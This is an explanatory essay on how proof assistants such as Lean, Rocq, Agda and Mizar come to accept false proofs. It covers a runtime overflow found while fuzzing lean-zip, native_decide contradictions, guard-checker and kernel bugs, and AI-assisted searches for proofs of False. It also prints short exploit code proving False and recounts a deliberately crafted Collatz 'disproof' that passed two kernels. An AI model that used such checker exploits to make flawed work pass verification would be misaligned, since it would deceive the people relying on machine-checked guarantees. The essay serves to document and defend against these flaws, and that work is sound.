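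Even if the compiler makes no mistakes, the compiled program runs with a runtime that usually hasn't been proved correct. An April 2026 test of the compression library lean-zip showed a practical consequence of this.

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had AI agents rewrite zlib, a very widely used C compression library, in Lean and prove theorems about it. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, presented the result in February as a sign that AI could already turn production software into verified software. Its main theorem, with the names shortened, is:

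```
decompress (compress data level) = data
```

The proof covers every compression level and any data smaller than one gigabyte. The size limit comes from a counter the agents used to bound the amount of work, much like Turner's "sledge-hammer", and not from compression itself. They chose a limit large enough for the proof to succeed.

Kiran Gopinathan (kirancodes) then tried to break the library and described the attempt in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent without telling it about the proofs. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, wrote 48 files by hand designed to trigger bugs, and ran several tools that detect memory errors. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

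They found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code but did find two other faults. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which has no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the program.

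The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, in the C++ function that reserves memory for arrays. The function added 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the request was close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wrapped around to a very small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes but let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and an archive could trigger it through the same unchecked size field that caused the crash. Version 4.29.1, released on April 14, fixed the fault and added checks to related code so that similar overflows would stop the program instead of corrupting memory (Lean, 2026).

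In *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a Hacker News discussion, several people called Gopinathan's title misleading because neither fault was in the proved code. One pointed out that Gopinathan hadn't tested the theorem, which would have meant looking for data that came back changed. Gopinathan replied that it was fair to look for bugs anywhere in the compiled program. A flaw in the runtime can let an attacker take over a user's machine even if the theorem still holds.

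The critics are right that nothing in the test counts against the proof, but the test isn't strong evidence for it either. Lean's ordinary rules already prevent most memory errors, even without a proof, so any program written entirely in Lean should have produced a clean result. A fairly well-written library in safe Rust might have done as well.

Gopinathan's objection is stronger as a criticism of how people describe such results. The theorem covers only data that the library compressed itself. As another participant in the discussion noted, it doesn't specify what `decompress` does with any other input, such as a hostile file. It would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, though other proofs and zlib's own tests rule this out for lean-zip. In a talk in May, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, still described the AI as having "proved the code correct", though the same slide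 named the property as round-trip correctness.

### Proofs that rely on running a program

An overflow in the runtime doesn't normally cast doubt on a Lean theorem, because the kernel checks proofs without running the programs they describe. But Lean offers a shortcut that makes a proof depend on the compiler and runtime.

Some proofs need a long calculation, such as a test that a large number is prime. Lean's kernel can do the calculation by applying definitions one step at a time, but this may take far too long. With the tactic `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it. According to Lean's documentation, if the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom asserting that result for the proof to use.

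In the OCaml counter example, a correct theorem did not describe the running program. With `native_decide`, an error in the running program can instead introduce a false result into the logic. Suppose a calculation equals 0 according to its definitions, but the compiled version returns 1. The kernel can prove that the result is 0, and `native_decide` can prove that it is 1. Together they prove that 0 equals 1, from which any other statement follows.

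Lean's libraries replace many definitions with faster code, which must also behave exactly like the original, and anyone can add more replacements. *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) therefore argues that using `native_decide` means trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", and that the only useful check is whether a proof avoids it. The Lean Language Reference, however, considers native computation generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide`, where the code involved is fixed and people have reviewed it.

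Trail of Bits, a security company, found a mismatch of this kind in September 2026 while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts a piece of a text. If the requested piece started at an extremely high position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. The company used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas the genuine machine-checked proof that Anthropic had announced took 13 million. Lean's editor displayed its usual tick marks for the false proof.

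Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days. The mismatch affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault, since it had accepted an axiom that the user's choice of tactic introduced.

Lean users had already collected several such contradictions in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025), a thread that Rute started in May 2025. That July, a Lean developer proposed fixing all the known ones, beginning with those that an AI system might stumble on while training with Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Rute also warned against blocking the method by searching for the tactic's name, because a proof can call the underlying function directly.

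Listing a theorem's axioms is more reliable. Until early 2026, every native calculation appeared in that list under the same general axioms. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that each calculation would get its own axiom, whose name shows which tactic and theorem it came from. The list for the false proof of Fermat's theorem included one of these. The change makes it easier to see what a proof relies on but doesn't make the calculation more trustworthy. Lean's external checkers can't check native calculations because they have no access to the compiler, so anyone who needs the checkers' assurance has to avoid native calculation.

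Rocq has a similar shortcut, `vm_compute`, which runs calculations on a fast virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple processor. The virtual machine is part of Rocq's kernel, so using it adds no axiom, and a proof's list of axioms doesn't show that the proof relied on it.

In 2015, Rocq's developers fixed a years-old bug in its virtual machine that made it possible to prove a contradiction. A data type in Rocq lists the forms its values can take, called constructors, and the type of true-or-false values has two. The virtual machine didn't leave enough room for the constructor's number, so in a type with more than 255 constructors it could confuse two different ones. A proof could then establish that two different values were equal. Few types have more than a dozen constructors, and hardly anyone would write one with over 255 by hand, so an honest user was unlikely to run into the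 bug. Rocq's separate proof checker wasn't affected, because it repeated the calculation the slow way instead of using the virtual machine.

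## How do termination checkers fail, and why does one endless loop break a proof system?

Rocq users can avoid its virtual machine, but every recursive definition must pass another part of the kernel, the guard checker, which decides whether the definition always finishes. If the checker wrongly accepts a function that never returns, a user can use it to prove any statement, whereas in an ordinary language such a function would only waste time.

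### Arguments that shrink

Rocq's rule is a version of Turner's requirement that a function call itself only on a piece of its input. Addition passes easily:

```coq
Fixpoint add (n m : nat) {struct n} : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => m
  | S k => S (add k m)
  end.
```

`O` is zero, and `S k` is the number after `k`. To add 2 and 3, the function calls itself on 1 and 3, then on 0 and 3, which returns 3. The two unfinished calls each add 1, giving 5. The annotation `{struct n}` marks `n` as the argument that Rocq requires to shrink with each call. In the last case, `n` is `S k` and the new call receives only `k`, so the function eventually reaches zero.

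*Termination Checking in Agda-Core* (Jacques, 2026) gives an example of a function that always finishes but fails this test. The function takes two numbers. It calls itself with the second reduced by 1 until the second is zero, then with the first reduced by 1 until both are zero. The sum of the two numbers falls at every call, but the rule requires a single argument that shrinks at every call, and neither number does.

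Agda, another proof assistant, accepts this function because it uses a more permissive rule, the size-change principle. For each call, Agda's checker records which arguments shrink and which stay the same. It then combines these records for every cycle of calls that could repeat forever, and requires some argument to shrink each time round. In Jacques's function, repeating one kind of call shrinks the second number, repeating the other shrinks the first, and a mixture shrinks both.

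Because of the halting problem, even a generous rule will reject some programs that always finish. Sometimes even mathematicians don't know whether a program finishes. The Syracuse sequence starts from any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. According to *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq* (Nowak and Rusu, 2026), it was still an open conjecture in September 2026 that a program repeating these steps until it reaches 1 always stops.

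Refusals of simpler programs are more annoying, because they can depend on details that make no difference to the result. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, show this with division by repeated subtraction:

```coq
Fixpoint minus (x y : nat) {struct x} : nat :=
  match x, y with
  | O, _ => O
  | _, O => x
  | S i, S j => minus i j
  end.
```

Fixpoint div (p q : nat) {struct p} : nat :=
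  match p with
  | O => O
  | S r => S (div (minus r q) q)
  end.
```

Rocq rejects `div` but accepts it if the first case of `minus` returns `x` instead of `O`. The two versions always give the same answer, because `x` is zero in that case. The guard checker tracks whether a value is a piece of the input, not how large it is, and `x` counts as a piece while a newly written `O` does not. With the change, every result of `minus r q` is `r` or a piece of `r`, and therefore smaller than `p`.

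A programmer who meets such a refusal can restructure the code, supply a proof of termination, or add a counter like those in CompCert and lean-zip. In Rocq, a function that needs its own termination proof isn't defined until that proof is complete, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants to write the program first. *While Loops in Coq* (2023) describes a way to write the program first and prove termination later, in which a loop that never ends has a special value meaning "undefined". Nowak and Rusu also prove two programs for the Syracuse sequence equivalent, without knowing whether either always stops, by comparing versions that stop after a limited number of steps. These methods keep the guarantee but take more work than switching off the check, which takes one line.

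### From a loop to a proof of anything

In Agda, as in Rocq and Lean, statements are types and proofs are programs. The statement False is a type with no values, so it should have no proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé show how one line changes that:

```coq
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint loop {A : Type} (k : nat) {struct k} : A := loop k.

Definition absurd : False := loop 0.
```

The function `loop` takes a number and is declared to return a value of type `A`, where `A` can be any type the user chooses. Its body only calls `loop` again with the same number. The type checker accepts the body because it is a call to `loop`, which is declared to return an `A`. This is circular, but it breaks no typing rule. If the user chooses False for `A`, then `loop 0` has type False, which makes it a proof of False.

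Every other statement follows from False, because such a proof only has to handle each possible value of the type False, and there are none.

In an ordinary language `loop` would be harmless, because a program that called it would hang before it could use the impossible value. But Rocq accepts a proof by checking its type, without running it. Without the guard checker, a program that never returns a value would therefore count as a proof just as much as one that does. As a proof, `loop` is circular because it assumes the statement it is supposed to prove. Recursion that passes the guard checker corresponds to proof by induction, which may assume the statement for smaller numbers but not for the number in question.

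Forbidding only loops whose type is False wouldn't keep Rocq consistent. Tan and Forster define a function that returns an ordinary number, but whose result for 1 equals that same result plus 1. This contradicts the fact, which Rocq can prove, that no number equals its own successor.

Termination rules out both problems. If every program finishes, a proof of False would also have to finish and produce a value of type False, built in one of the ways the type allows, but the type allows none. Tan and Forster give this as the standard argument for Rocq's consistency, and it depends on the guard checker being correct.

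### Switches that turn off the check

All five languages in the table let programmers write recursion that the checker hasn't approved, but they differ in what a reviewer can find out afterwards.

| Language | Declared switch | What a reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Unset Guard Checking`, or `bypass_check(guard)` on one definition | `Print Assumptions` and the separate proof checker list the definitions concerned |
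| Agda | A `TERMINATING` marker, or the option `--no-termination-check` | The option `--safe` makes Agda reject both |
| Idris | `partial` on a function, or `assert_total` around an expression | The command `:total` reports partial functions, but it takes `assert_total` on trust |
| Dafny | `decreases *` on a method or loop | Callers need the same mark, and `dafny audit` lists the methods |
| Lean | `partial` on a function | The list of axioms shows nothing, because the logic gains no new assumption |

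Idris is a programming language that can also express proofs. Unless the programmer asks for total functions, it accepts ones that may not finish, so a looping "proof" is easy to write, but the `:total` command reports that it isn't total. `assert_total` is more troublesome because it makes the checker treat an expression as total without verifying it, and only a text search finds where it was used.

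Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against specifications, separates executable code from proofs. A method marked `decreases *` is allowed to run forever, so Dafny can accept it even if its specification describes an impossible result. Dafny doesn't allow that mark on lemmas, so a method that never returns doesn't count as a proof.

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` list is useful but has had gaps. According to the official record of critical bugs, reproduced in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, from version 8.11 until 8.14 the list missed some switches used inside a section (a temporary grouping of definitions) once the section was closed. A similar gap involving modules dates from version 8.6 and was still listed as open in the copy of the record supplied with version 8.20. Rocq's separate checker rejects files affected by either gap, so a reviewer who relies on the list should run that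 checker too. Monniaux and Boulmé used the checker to confirm that CompCert's developers had not switched off any guard checks.

### Lean's partial functions

Lean's `partial` is less dangerous than Rocq's switch. A programmer could use it for a function that counts the steps of the Syracuse sequence. The compiled program would run the recursive code and might never stop, but the kernel receives only a name and a type, with no definition that a proof could unfold.

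This blocks both contradictions described above. Before accepting a partial function, Lean requires evidence that its return type has at least one value. Zero is enough for a function that returns a number, but Lean rejects a partial function that returns a proof of False, because False has no values. Nobody can prove that a partial function's result equals itself plus 1 either, because the proof would need the function's definition, which the kernel doesn't have. This also means programmers can prove almost nothing about what the function does. To prove that the step counter is correct, a programmer has to write it another way.

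For ordinary recursive functions, Lean's kernel has only recursors, as Tan and Forster note, and no counterpart to Rocq's guard checker. The recursor for natural numbers takes a result for zero and a rule for turning the result for `k` into the result for `k + 1`. For addition, the result for zero is `m` and the rule is "add 1". The recursor makes all the repeated calls itself, always moving from a number to the one before it. Users have nowhere to put a call on the same number, so they can't write `loop` in this form.

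People who write Lean don't usually see recursors. They write functions much as they would in Rocq, and software outside the kernel translates them into recursors. If the translation is wrong, the kernel should reject it, so the likely outcome is an error message rather than a proof of False. The kernel still has to handle each data type and its recursor correctly, and it doesn't always do so. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a soundness bug in the kernel's treatment of nested data types.

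### Faults in Rocq's guard checker

Rocq can't remove this risk from its kernel so easily, because the guard checker is part of the kernel. Most of the dates below come from the official record and Rocq's release notes, and some of the earliest are approximate.

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Variable numbers not adjusted | probably 1994 | December 2008 |
| Conflict with propositional extensionality | about 1996 | October 2014 |
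| Wrong variable numbers in nested definitions of infinite data | about 2000 | April 2014 |
| Two oversights involving fields of records | 2014 | March and July 2016 |
| Calls between functions in a nested group | 2024 | March 2026 |

The faults that Rocq's developers repaired in December 2008 and April 2014 were bookkeeping errors, and each had gone unnoticed for roughly 14 years. The kernel identifies variables by number instead of name. The number is how many layers out the variable was introduced, so the checker has to adjust it when moving an expression into another layer. If it doesn't, it may look up the wrong variable and treat an argument as having shrunk when it hasn't. According to the official record, anyone is unlikely to trigger the 2008 fault by chance, which helps explain why it lasted so long.

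Newer versions have had similar problems. Rocq Prover's *Release of Rocq 9.1* (2025) lists fixes to incorrect guard checking first among its main changes, and the changelog describes three inconsistencies. In one, the checker examined the argument that was supposed to shrink but did not check the other arguments for forbidden calls.

The 2024 fault is the clearest case of a convenience that weakened the checker. That year, Hugo Herbelin relaxed the rule so that programmers could write nested recursive functions more simply. The relaxed checker looks for parameters that every call passes on unchanged. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the routine that finds them checked only the calls a function made to itself. If two functions called only each other, it treated all their parameters as unchanged, even when one passed the other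 a larger value. Rocq could then accept an endless definition and a proof of False, and `Print Assumptions` showed nothing suspicious.

Another fault arose when a recursive function passed itself to another function. The checker examined the receiving function for forbidden calls unless that function was also recursive, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail*. VulnCheck, the security company behind the entry, lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected, which may mean that the fault is very old or only that nobody has traced its origin.

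Some faults leave the logic intact but still let a program run forever. Rocq simplifies a definition before checking that it terminates, because otherwise it would reject some definitions in its own standard library. On the project's issue tracker, akr (2018) traced the problem to simplifications that erase part of the program. If the erased part contains an endless call, the checker misses it. OCaml normally evaluates a function's inputs even if the function doesn't use them, so a program extracted from Rocq to OCaml could run the call and hang. In 2022, Herbelin tightened the rule so that the checker also examines erased parts.

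### When an axiom makes different types equal

Propositional extensionality is the axiom that two statements are equal if each implies the other. It seems harmless, and one of Rocq's set libraries assumed it from about 1996. According to the official record, the library was inconsistent from the start, but nobody discovered this for about 17 years.

The conflict arises because the guard checker determines size from how a value's type is built. The axiom can make two types equal that are built differently, and a program can then swap one for the other during a recursion.

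In the mailing-list discussion *Propositional extensionality*, Abel (2014) adapted the paradox to Agda. This version uses two impossible statements, A and B. A proof of A would contain a proof of False, and a proof of B would contain a postponed proof of A. Since neither has a proof, each implies the other, and the axiom makes them equal. Proving B is then enough to prove A. Agda lets a definition of infinite data refer to itself inside a postponed part, so that it can produce the data one piece at a time. The proof of A can therefore refer to itself inside the postponed part of the proof of B, and False follows.

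Abel added that this older Agda mechanism for infinite data had never been sound. But Dénès (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, took the Agda version as a sign of "more than just an implementation bug", and that seems right. Even if Rocq's rule had been implemented as intended, it would still have conflicted with an axiom that many mathematicians accept. Rocq's developers kept the axiom usable by narrowing the rule.

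The narrower rule didn't prevent every contradiction. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes one that appears when a program converts an argument along an equality between types. The contradiction requires two axioms that follow from univalence, a principle that treats equivalent types as equal. These axioms are consistent with Rocq's underlying theory, so VulnCheck blames the guard checker. When OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) appeared on August 24, version 9.2.0 was still affected, and Rocq's developers hadn't merged a proposed fix.

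### Sized types in Agda

Sized types are an attempt to remove this dependence on how a program is written. The programmer's types include an upper bound on a value's size, and a function may call itself only at a smaller bound. In the division example, the type of `minus` could state that the result is never larger than the first input. The freshly written zero would then no longer be a problem in Rocq, because only the stated size would matter. Adding sized types to an existing language is harder because, according to *Is Sized Typing for Coq Practical?* (2019), earlier proposals needed substantial additions to Rocq's language that would have made existing code incompatible.

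Agda's optional sized types let users prove that true equals false. In April 2020, Pitts (2020), in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)*, confirmed that this worked even with `--safe` on. This is worse than a flaw in an openly unsafe option, because people used `--safe` to rule out such problems. In the same discussion, Danielsson (2020) didn't think anyone was working on a repair.

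In October 2020, the mailing-list thread *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False* reported another contradiction in Agda's safe mode and pointed to three earlier reports of trouble with sized types. One participant suspected a new kind of fault because the example didn't use Agda's infinite size, which had been involved in earlier problems.

With sized types, the long delay came after the flaw was discovered. In 2021, Agda's developers stopped allowing sized types in safe mode, which protects people who use that mode but doesn't repair the feature. In June 2026, Jacques still described implementations of sized types as having known issues.

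### Permissive checkers and simple ones

A permissive checker accepts more of the programs people naturally write, so they have less reason to switch it off. It is also harder to get right. Rocq's guard checker is about 1,000 lines of OCaml, and its developers have loosened and tightened it several times since 1994. Tan and Forster say that it has no exact specification, so nobody can prove it correct.

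Even specialists find parts of it obscure. In notes on the code that protects against the extensionality paradox, Tan mentions a document by another researcher who didn't understand the reason for the restriction either. Tan suggests that Dénès, who wrote the first version, might be able to explain it.

Lean's recursors allow a much simpler kernel rule and seem better for checking proofs, since the kernel should reject a function that was translated incorrectly. Among other advantages, Rocq's style lets extraction turn recursive functions into more natural OCaml. Mangin and Sozeau (2018) set out to translate one style into the other in *From guarded to well-founded*, and wrote that the two should be equally powerful. But many existing Rocq proofs rely on the permissive rule, and a sudden change to recursors would break them.

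Tan and Forster are therefore trying to make the existing checker easier to trust. They have rewritten it in Rocq as part of MetaRocq, a project that formalises Rocq in itself. MetaRocq already had a verified type checker, but its proofs assumed a suitable guard checker. The next steps are to write down the rule the code follows and prove that the code obeys it. Eventually, they hope to show that everything the current rule accepts also makes sense in a simpler system. Rocq's consistency would then depend on the simpler system, although Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents Rocq from proving its own consistency in full.

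For Agda, Jacques instead requires the checker to produce evidence that a function meets the rule. The search for evidence can then safely be complicated, because the type checker rejects evidence that doesn't fit. This worked for a simplified version of the guard condition. For the more permissive size-change principle, Jacques wrote down the rules but didn't finish a working checker, because the evidence has to cover infinitely many possible cycles of calls.

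## How have proof assistants come to accept proofs of false statements?

Mistakes in parts of a proof kernel other than the guard checker can also let through a proof of False. Rocq's developers have recorded dozens of critical bugs since 2004, most of them outside the guard checker. In July 2026, Lean's official kernel and an independently written one both accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture.

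### What a kernel checks

Most of a proof assistant is software for finding proofs. In Lean and Rocq, tactics and metaprograms can search by any method, but they must produce a proof term, which is the proof written as a program. The kernel computes this program's type and checks that it matches the statement.

A tactic can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 by submitting a term that proves 4 = 4, because the kernel calculates 2 + 2, gets 4, and treats the two statements as the same. If a faulty tactic submits the same term as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel again gets 4 and rejects the proof. Users therefore don't have to trust the automation, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains in its introduction to Lean.

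A kernel therefore needs typing rules, a way to calculate, and rules about which data types users may define. Lean and Rocq also sort types into levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself. Without the levels, users could prove False through a paradox similar to Russell's, which concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

Isabelle and HOL Light use a different design, which Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s with a system called LCF. In both, "theorem" is a data type in the programming language ML, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. One function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". A faulty tactic can call these functions in the wrong order and fail to reach its goal, but it can't create a theorem any other way. ML's type checker enforces this, so the system doesn't have to store the proof.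 Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, therefore calls stored proofs "a huge waste of space" in *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025).

Both designs depend on a correct kernel that other code can't interfere with. A metaprogram that runs in the same process as the kernel may be able to change the kernel's memory and so get a false statement accepted, even if the kernel's rules are sound.

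### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's official list of bugs goes back to version 8.0, from 2004. The copy that Debian distributes with version 8.20 records 49 fixed bugs, one more that was probably harmless, and six that were still open.

| Component | Repaired bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 19 | Translating names into OCaml could make two of them identical, so that Rocq confused True with False |
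| Universes | 7 | Rocq simplified one level to the level below it |
| Basic typing rules | 6 | The kernel left out a substitution inside a definition |
| Axioms and specifications in libraries | 6 | A library described a floating-point comparison incorrectly |
| Modules | 5 | Compiled files omitted some constraints on universes |
| Record fields | 3 | The guard checker skipped some arguments |
| Other | 3 | Rocq didn't properly check compiled files when loading them |

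Five of the 49 entries concern the guard checker, and they are spread over three rows of the table. The largest group comes from calculation, which Rocq's developers sped up by adding the virtual machine and a compiler to machine code. Many of these faults involve fast arithmetic, floating-point numbers or arrays. Three could let a proof run arbitrary code, so a maliciously written proof might have taken over the program checking it.

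By the usual estimate, people find about one critical bug in Rocq each year. The rate may be higher, since the list has 55 repaired and open entries from about 20 years, though some are minor and at least one affects only the separate checker.

The list describes the six open bugs as follows:

- The virtual machine can overflow a buffer when it handles extremely large records or functions.
- Calculating with badly typed expressions, which unsafe tactics can create, can corrupt memory. Outside a deliberate attack, this would almost certainly just crash Rocq.
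- The kernel and the separate checker both accept incorrect information about which names refer to the same thing. The risk is "low" because exploiting this takes a plugin or a hand-made compiled file.
- The separate checker doesn't examine built-in operations closely enough. The risk is "none", again because an attacker would need a hand-made file.
- The other two are gaps in `Print Assumptions`, including the one from version 8.6 mentioned earlier. The list rates both as moderate risks for people who rely on that command alone.

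One of those last two gaps was still open in August 2026, according to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*. A new flaw in how Rocq tracks universe checking was also reported that month. Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026) records that the Linux distribution Fedora resolved it in October by moving to Rocq 9.3.0.

A bug that requires a hand-made file may be rated "none", but it can still be a risk to someone who receives a compiled file from a stranger.

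### Four contradictions in Mizar

Andrzej Trybulec designed Mizar in 1973, and its library has grown to more than 65,000 theorems. Mizar has no small kernel, so its analyzer and checker, which make up most of the program, both have to be correct. For most of Mizar's history, only members of its user association could read the source code, and joining required contributing a formal proof.

Carneiro (2023), in *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust*, describes rewriting the Mizar proof checker line by line. The new version checked the whole Mizar library in 11.8 minutes on eight processor cores, almost five times as fast as the original. During the rewrite, Carneiro also found several memory errors and four ways to prove False.

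One fault was an arithmetic overflow in Mizar, which simplifies polynomials automatically and stored their exponents as 32-bit numbers without checking that they fit. A very large exponent could therefore wrap around and be treated as a small one. Another fault was in the code that applies general rules to particular cases. It ignored the word "not", so the rule "if P then P" could justify "if 1 = 1 then 1 ≠ 1".

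The other two faults involved statements with three dots in the middle. In one, Mizar dropped an alternative when it wrote such a statement out in full, which could turn "2 = 1 or 1 = 1" into "2 = 1". The other is more interesting because the method itself was wrong. Consider this statement:

```
1+1 ≠ 3 and ... and 2+2 ≠ 3
```

A single statement in Mizar could mean that none of the numbers from 2 to 4 equals 3, which is false, or that doubling 1 or 2 never gives 3, which is true. Mizar stored the intended meaning, but it compared two such statements by their first and last parts only. It could therefore accept a proof of the true version as a proof of the false one.

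Carneiro unknowingly copied this mistake into the Rust version and later found it in both programs. Fixing it also required repairing library proofs that depended on the old behaviour. Mizar's developers fixed all four faults in version 8.1.14. None of the library's proofs had exploited them, although 46 articles relied on a fifth, less serious bug.

Rewriting a program is a good way to find wrong lines of code, because the programmer has to understand each line before translating it, but it is a much weaker test of the method behind the code. Mizar has no written specification, so Carneiro had to follow the original code closely and acknowledges that this limited what the new program could detect.

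### An AI search for proofs of False

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, look for proofs of False in Rocq and in three kernels for Lean. The three were the official kernel, written in C++; nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust; and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. Claude had hints from experts and used about 72 hours of compute.

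| System | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The successes are solid evidence because anyone can run a proof of False and see whether the system accepts it, regardless of how much help Claude had in finding the proof.

The comparison between systems is much less certain. A good hint can save days of searching, and its quality depends on how well the expert knows that system's weak points. Rocq has a public list of past faults, sorted by component and often with examples, so an adviser has far more to draw on. If Claude had better hints for one system than for another, the counts partly measure the quality of the hints. A fair test would give every system the same time and either no hints or equally useful ones, though it's hard to see how anyone would establish that hints were equally useful.

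Rocq's kernel also contains a guard checker and a virtual machine, and Lean's has neither, so a higher count for Rocq wouldn't be surprising even in a fair test. Lean's count of zero shows only that one search found nothing, and within five months people had found several soundness bugs in its official kernel.

### Lean's kernel in July 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on July 22. The kernel requires definitions and theorems to be complete, with no variables left over from an unfinished construction, but it didn't check this for opaque definitions, whose contents proofs can't unfold.

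The release note from Lean (2026) plays down the danger. A metaprogram could use the bug to prove anything, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, which has the proof rechecked separately from the program that built it.

The second bug was worse. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that the Syracuse sequence described earlier always reaches 1. The proof contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

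Nobody seems to have believed the Collatz proof for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar knew about the bug and used it "cheekily" to promote a new company, whose technology includes a proof checker with its own correctness proof. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could find the trick.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour later. They released it the same day as version 4.32.2.

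#### The missing check

The fault lay in how the kernel handles nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees, so that the definition of "tree" contains "list of trees". ammkrn's *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that Lean's kernel temporarily rewrites a nested definition as several types defined together. For the tree, it would create a type just for lists of trees and process the two types side by side.

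The container, here the list, may take parameters that none of its constructors mention. The rewriting removed these parameters and the arguments the definition supplied for them. The kernel checked only the rewritten version, so it never checked whether the removed arguments obeyed the typing rules. The fix makes the kernel check them.

Lean's front end, the software that turns source text into terms for the kernel, already made this check, so anyone who typed the bad definition in the ordinary way would have got an error message. Triggering the bug required a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

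Some people suggested restricting metaprograms for this reason. De Moura calls the idea misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter its memory. He seems right, because if the kernel's safety depended on the front end, users would have to trust both, and a separate kernel would serve little purpose.

All of this makes an accident unlikely, but Rocq's recent record is worse in that respect. Its fault in calls between nested functions, which the previous section described, needed no plugin, axiom or unsafe setting, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72703*.

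#### Why the second kernel accepted the proof

nanoda didn't have the same bug. It did examine the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had a fault of its own. An expression that extracts a field from a record includes the name of the record's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof was built so that the part the official kernel never looked at was also something the older nanoda would accept.

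Jeremy Chen reported the bug in nanoda, and its maintainers fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

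This time, comparator alone did not protect users. Unlike the first bug, this one persisted after the proof was exported from Lean and rechecked elsewhere. Lean's developers urged people who have to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

With help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, the developers then searched the kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and repaired six more faults as a result. The notes for version 4.33.0, released by Lean (2026) on August 10, classify three of these as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug, while the other two had no known effect on soundness. One of the three soundness bugs arose because the kernel failed to recognise that some types might be logical statements and not ordinary data. This bug could also get past comparator unless the user ran another checker such as nanoda.

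The two bugs from July bring the total to five confirmed soundness bugs in one release. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody ever found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of the language. Lean 3 had a simpler kernel, but models like these also never searched it for bugs.

### Did an independent kernel catch every bug?

In March 2026, de Moura claimed that an independent kernel had caught every bug in Lean's official one. A June presentation from Lean (2026) similarly argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In July, however, both kernels accepted the false proof, so there was no disagreement to expose the problem.

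The claim holds only if we count the latest version of nanoda. That version rejects Kumar's proof, and de Moura adds that nanoda caught all the faults found with OpenAI's help. But people rely on the version they have installed, and someone whose copy of nanoda was a week old would have seen two kernels accept a proof that the Collatz conjecture was false.

The record is also biased toward bugs that kernels don't share. If every kernel accepts a false proof, comparing them doesn't reveal the bug, so it isn't counted as a failure until somebody finds it another way.

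A second kernel still makes an honest mistake much less likely to go unnoticed, because the proof would have to trigger an unrelated bug in each kernel by chance. It offers less protection against an attacker, who can look for a bug in each kernel and write a proof that uses both. It also offers less protection when the kernels share a design. For example, lean4lean had the same nested-type bug as the official kernel because its code for data types is a port of the official code, just as Carneiro's Rust version of Mizar had inherited a faulty method.

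How much this matters depends partly on whether people would notice a false proof anyway. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on this between Max and Thomas, who wrote it. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers look at and discuss it, and the flaw still takes 48 hours or more to discover.

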